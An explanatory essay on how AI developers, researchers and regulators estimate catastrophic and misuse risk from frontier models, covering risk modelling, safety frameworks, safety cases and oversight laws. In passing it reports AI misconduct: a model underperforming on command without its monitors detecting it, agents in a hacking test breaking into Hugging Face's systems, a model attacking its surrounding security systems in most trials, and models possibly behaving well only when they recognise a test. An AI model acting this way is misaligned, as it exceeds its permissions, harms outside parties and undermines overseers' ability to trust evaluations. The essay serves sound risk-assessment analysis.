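Readers cannot check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. The estimate's credibility therefore depends largely on judgement, even though it looks like a measurement. METR acknowledges this and adds that its own researchers have doubts about how to interpret the data.

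### Calculating the risk of misuse

A trend line shows what AI can do, not how much harm will follow. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to calculate the harm with a method that borrows from the fault trees and event trees of reactor engineers. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
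2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
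5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, to get a distribution for the yearly damage.

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5 per cent succeed, and that each success costs 200,000 dollars. The expected damage is

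100 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $20 million.

Now suppose that AI increases the number of groups by 20 per cent, the attempts each group makes by 25 per cent and the damage per success by 10 per cent, and raises the success rate to 6 per cent. The total nearly doubles, to 39.6 million dollars, though no factor has grown by more than a quarter. Errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are double their true values, the total is 16 times its true value.

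Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, the results include the very high totals that their answers imply.

### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one scenario, in which criminals extort money from small businesses, because a single scenario could require up to 50 sets of estimates from each person.

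For each factor and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and gave a second round of estimates. The experts had to use their judgement because no data connect success on a benchmark task with, for example, the number of criminals who attempt an attack.

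The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement about these quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their estimates of the chances of success stayed about equally spread out. Part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

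For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different invented experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The human answers implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger.

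The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. That could be because they were right, or because one language model played all five roles and overlooked much the same things in each. Their estimates of how much an AI model would help were sometimes lower for a model that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt stated that it could also solve all the easier ones.

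In two of the nine scenarios, today's AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts had argued that current tools might slow skilled attackers down, but part of the reduction came from the way they expressed uncertainty. The study often calculates the mean of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If damage per attack is most likely 2 million dollars but could be anywhere from 1 to 15 million, the mean is 4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to 1.5 to 2.5 million, the mean falls to 2 million. The estimated risk halves, although nobody has given a reason to expect less damage in a typical attack.

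*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes a further problem with using language models to estimate AI risk. The method is circular, because the models are the technology being assessed. As they become more capable, they may recognise an assessment and give biased answers. The paper doesn't rule out using them, since experts who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. But even if the models' estimates closely matched those of human experts, that would not show they were accurate, because nobody has checked the human estimates against outcomes either.

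### What would validate a risk model?

An insurer can check a flood risk model against flood records. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because they have not happened, and the models are meant to help people avoid them. There is more data on ordinary cybercrime, but victims often do not disclose attacks, and reported losses vary widely between sources. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

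Murray and colleagues see an advantage in using numbers, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses do not change, people will know that something needs reviewing. It may be hard to tell what, because the cyber models assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities and leave out any new defences. If losses stayed flat, the experts might have overestimated how much AI helps attackers, or companies might have improved their safeguards. The prediction is much easier to test if the modellers say in advance how they would tell these explanations apart.

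Researchers can also test parts of a risk model. In one kind of trial, they give novices access to an AI model, set them a task and measure how much the AI helps. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing such results with the risk model's estimate for the same step. This would provide direct evidence about that step, but not about how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do, the quantities on which the nine experts disagreed most.

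Sensitivity analysis, which varies one input at a time across its plausible range, is an easier check and shows where better evidence would help most. But a model can pass it and still be wrong, because varying the inputs will not reveal a missing scenario. Participants in the workshop thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover so few of the ways harm could occur.

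The inputs may also rise and fall together. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, partly because nobody has the data to estimate so many relationships. A more detailed model can therefore be less reliable than a simple one.

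### What the models offer now

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from the cyber study for decisions. They recommend using the study for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first, and for finding where experts disagree. A critic who thinks the total is too high can propose a different value for the number of attackers or the damage per attack.

Jackson and colleagues add that agreement between models on a ranking can matter more than the accuracy of their totals. If two models give very different estimates of yearly damage, but in both, one defence prevents more damage than another, that is some reason to choose the first. The agreement is stronger evidence if different people built the models from different data.

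The cyber study's rankings need some caution because they depend on simulated experts in eight of the nine scenarios. In the one scenario where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities than the humans did, but similar estimates of the chances of success. If they did the same elsewhere, the rankings would understate the importance of extra attackers and extra attempts. The study found that attempts per attacker were not the largest source of change in any scenario. More human estimates would help to show whether this is true of cybercrime or results from a bias in the language model's estimates.

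## How do AI developers and regulators decide which estimates count?

The people who built the cyber risk models advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but companies still have to decide whether each new AI model is safe enough to release. The largest developers make this decision under written safety frameworks, which list a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and set a threshold for each. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks also set conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards are too weak.

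Under such a framework, the company asks what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. These questions are easier to test than the probability of a disaster, which nobody has to state. The answers still depend on somebody's judgement about whether a measurement, such as a test score, satisfies a written rule. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards and the company's leaders decide, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on the model's abilities and safety.

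### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's framework has a level of danger called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

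On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI had a few days of test results and some expert assessments, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. The August statement needed much less evidence than the September conclusion, since a company may be unable to rule out a danger simply because it hasn't finished looking. This lower requirement for evidence makes such a statement a sensible trigger for precautions.

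OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs programs, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

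OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system, and gave it no hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the released version. It took control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

Someone then had to judge whether these results covered "many" well-defended critical systems. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A strict reader could have concluded that Astra fell short of the threshold.

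OpenAI's decision seems reasonable, because wrongly calling a model Critical causes some delay and inconvenience, while failing to call a dangerous model Critical could leave it with weak safeguards. The decision also went against the company's immediate interests, since the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as OpenAI warned according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This makes the finding more credible than one that had no downside for the company, though a reputation for dangerous skill may also attract customers.

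The company had more to gain from its other conclusion, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Suppose an attacker has ten jailbreaks as good as those in the test, and each works or fails independently. The chance that at least one works is

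1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59 per cent.

This differs from the chance of a successful attack because OpenAI has other safeguards, such as software that looks for misuse. But people still have to judge whether the safeguards together are strong enough, and OpenAI keeps private some details that could help attackers.

### Faster research and new weapons

Anthropic's findings about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September, were more reassuring. The *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

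The words "sustained" and "attribute" matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a twofold speed-up, which may still be compatible with Anthropic's finding. If extra staff and computing power alone would have raised the pace by 25%, the speed-up due to AI would be 2/1.25, or 1.6 times, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would become about 1.0 to 2.4. But a slightly different definition, or a different guess about the effect of extra staff, could put Anthropic on the other side of the threshold.

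Anthropic separates the ability to help make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from the ability to help make new ones (CB-2). It treated Opus 5.5 as having only CB-1, mainly because the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Aviation regulators also compare a new airliner with its predecessor, but they have decades of flights to rely on. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 only "with some uncertainty", so comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 carries that uncertainty over. Small differences can also add up. If a model has five successors, each 10 per cent more capable than the last, the fifth is 61 per cent more capable than the original.

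Anthropic also writes its own thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company had updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for new weapons. The revised thresholds may well be better than the old ones, but the change makes earlier and later findings harder to compare.

### When every model passes

A test can rule out a danger if its tasks are easier than the dangerous task. For example, a model that can't exploit a known flaw even when given a description of it is very unlikely to break into a well-defended system on its own. Passing the test, however, shows only that a model can do the easier task.

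Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and that any dangerous model would pass a certain test. If one harmless model in five also passes, a pass raises the chance to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 36 per cent,

and a fail reduces it to zero. Once every harmless model passes too, a pass leaves the chance at 10 per cent, and no model fails. Developers call such a test saturated. OpenAI has retired the two cyber tests it used for its lower High threshold for this reason.

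Developers sometimes rely on staff opinion when tests can't settle whether a model is below a risk threshold. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test in which the model had to make a program run faster. In one set-up it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well above the 300-fold speed-up that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic then based its finding that the model was below the autonomy threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff and on qualitative impressions. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about a later model, writing that the tests are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes".

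Staff impressions of a model deserve some weight. People who use it every day get quick feedback on whether it can do their work, so on that question they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuitive judgment. But they are few, work for the company, and may know which answer would complicate a release.

Companies also write harder tests, but someone must then choose the threshold. In one of OpenAI's new biology tests, a model must predict how mutations change the activity of a human protein. A perfect score is 1, and OpenAI treats 0.60 as a warning sign. It chose this figure after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting a threshold is difficult. Astra scored 0.40, but nobody has measured how good a model must be at this task before it can help to design a dangerous virus.

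Test scores can also be too high or too low. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test files that each question had a single right answer. A low score rules out a danger only if the model performed as well as it could. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but it does mean that the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a low score is genuine.

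### Safety cases

As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, the written arguments that engineers make for nuclear plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

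A safety case combines the two kinds of credibility. Its written structure lets outsiders check each step, as a fixed procedure would, but experts have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. Here is a simplified, invented case for the claim that releasing a certain model will not make a major cyberattack on hospitals much more likely:

| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
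| The model can't carry out such an attack alone | It fails at easier tasks that the attack would require | Test scores, and checks that the model was trying |
| Criminals can't get much help from it | It refuses, and separate software blocks most of what gets through | Attempts by outside testers to defeat these safeguards |
| The company would stop an attack in time | Monitors would alert staff, who could close the account | Drills with staged misuse |

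A critic can challenge any claim. If someone invents a jailbreak that gets past both the model and the blocking software, the second claim fails, and the case then depends more on the first and third. The claims support one another only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, just as backup pumps add little safety if the same fault can disable them all.

Anthropic's August report takes a similar form for the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Some of its eight main claims are that dangerous misalignment is unlikely or would do little harm, and others are that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could weaken several claims at once, because most tests of a model's behaviour would give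 misleading results if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

The best argument for safety cases is that they make hidden assumptions easier to find. One of Anthropic's eight claims is that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Lewis and his colleagues complained that no reactor study could be complete, but a safety case can at least make its author defend the claim that the analysis is complete.

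The main objection is that a company can decide to release a model and then collect arguments for doing so. This has happened with other technologies. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards.

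The same could happen with AI, where the people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance about that model went further than its evidence in places, partly because the AI models judging its behaviour were very similar to the model itself. The paper doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. The August report also includes a review, written by Anthropic's own AI, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a human critic with a reason to disagree. A company could reduce the problem by stating in advance which results would stop the release and by paying an independent team to write the opposing case.

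### The Hugging Face incident

During an OpenAI hacking test in July 2026, the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident, which did not involve Astra, was an unplanned check on published assessments.

Before the incident, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but not Critical. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk of its new model, Opus 5, as very low. By 1 September, it had raised the rating for its newest models to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

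The incident doesn't show that any of these ratings was false. A model can break into a company without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical, and "very low" described the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its rating in response to evidence. But without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it thought the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

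The incident better shows what the testers had left out. OpenAI later built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of trials. If the trials were independent, three would have had a 91 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour, so a small sample would have been enough if anyone had thought of this test before July. It is a little unfair to judge the earlier testing by this result, because OpenAI designed the new test after learning what to look for.

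OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. This implies that the agents were running without those safeguards. If so, an assessment of the public product could have been correct and still missed the danger, because it would have covered customers' use of the model but not the company's own testing. Similarly, the farm workers' weedkiller was safe only under conditions that were often missing in the fields.

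The gap extended beyond one test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of another model had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI described strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training.

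Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems in the new test. By the zero-failure calculation used for software, even 300 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100, and only for situations like those in the test. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card six days after publishing it, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

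### What governments ask for

In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may give the estimate as a number, a score or a word such as "moderate". They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify their decisions in a report to the EU's AI Office. In most cases they must bring in independent evaluators.

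California's law defines a catastrophe by numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, but developers don't have to say how likely one is. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

Under the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, the companies commit to still less. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Courts cannot enforce it. Illinois, by contrast, has an audit law, which gives outside opinion a legal basis.

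These measures mostly require procedures and outside opinions, and leave the developer to choose the estimate. Governments have good reason not to demand a probability of catastrophe by law, because companies would produce one whether or not they had the evidence. The aircraft software guidelines avoided the same problem. But an auditor who checks only that a company followed its framework learns little about whether the framework's thresholds are set at the right level.

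Which activities a rule covers also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released to others, and to internal use only in some cases where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. After the Hugging Face incident, a regulator has reason to ask whether the framework covers company tests.

### Who can dispute an estimate?

Railways and electricity companies could question the Army Corps of Engineers about its forecasts in public hearings. AI developers also have rivals with comparable expertise, but they keep their evidence private because of those rivals, as Anthropic did when METR assessed its research. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that an outsider has seen the evidence, which is better than trusting only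 the company that sells the model.

Outside tests before a release are usually narrower. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as evaluators. METR (2026) reports that it worked without pay, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation before METR approved the final text. METR also stated that it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The outside findings were consistent with Anthropic's own, as Anthropic says, but ten days of tests with a different purpose could easily have been consistent with several other conclusions.

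Even limited outside work can make public facts that cast doubt on a developer's conclusions. OpenAI's own system card includes Irregular's finding that Astra never beat a fully hardened target, which gives readers grounds to question the Critical rating. Critics of Anthropic's system cards have used published details in the same way. These critics can dispute how a developer reasons from a test to a conclusion, but they cannot dispute measurements they have never seen.

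A regulator could examine a developer's private evidence without passing it to competitors, just as reviewers with security clearance check the calculations for nuclear warheads. The regulator would need staff who understand the models well enough to disagree with the developer, but many people with that knowledge work for developers.
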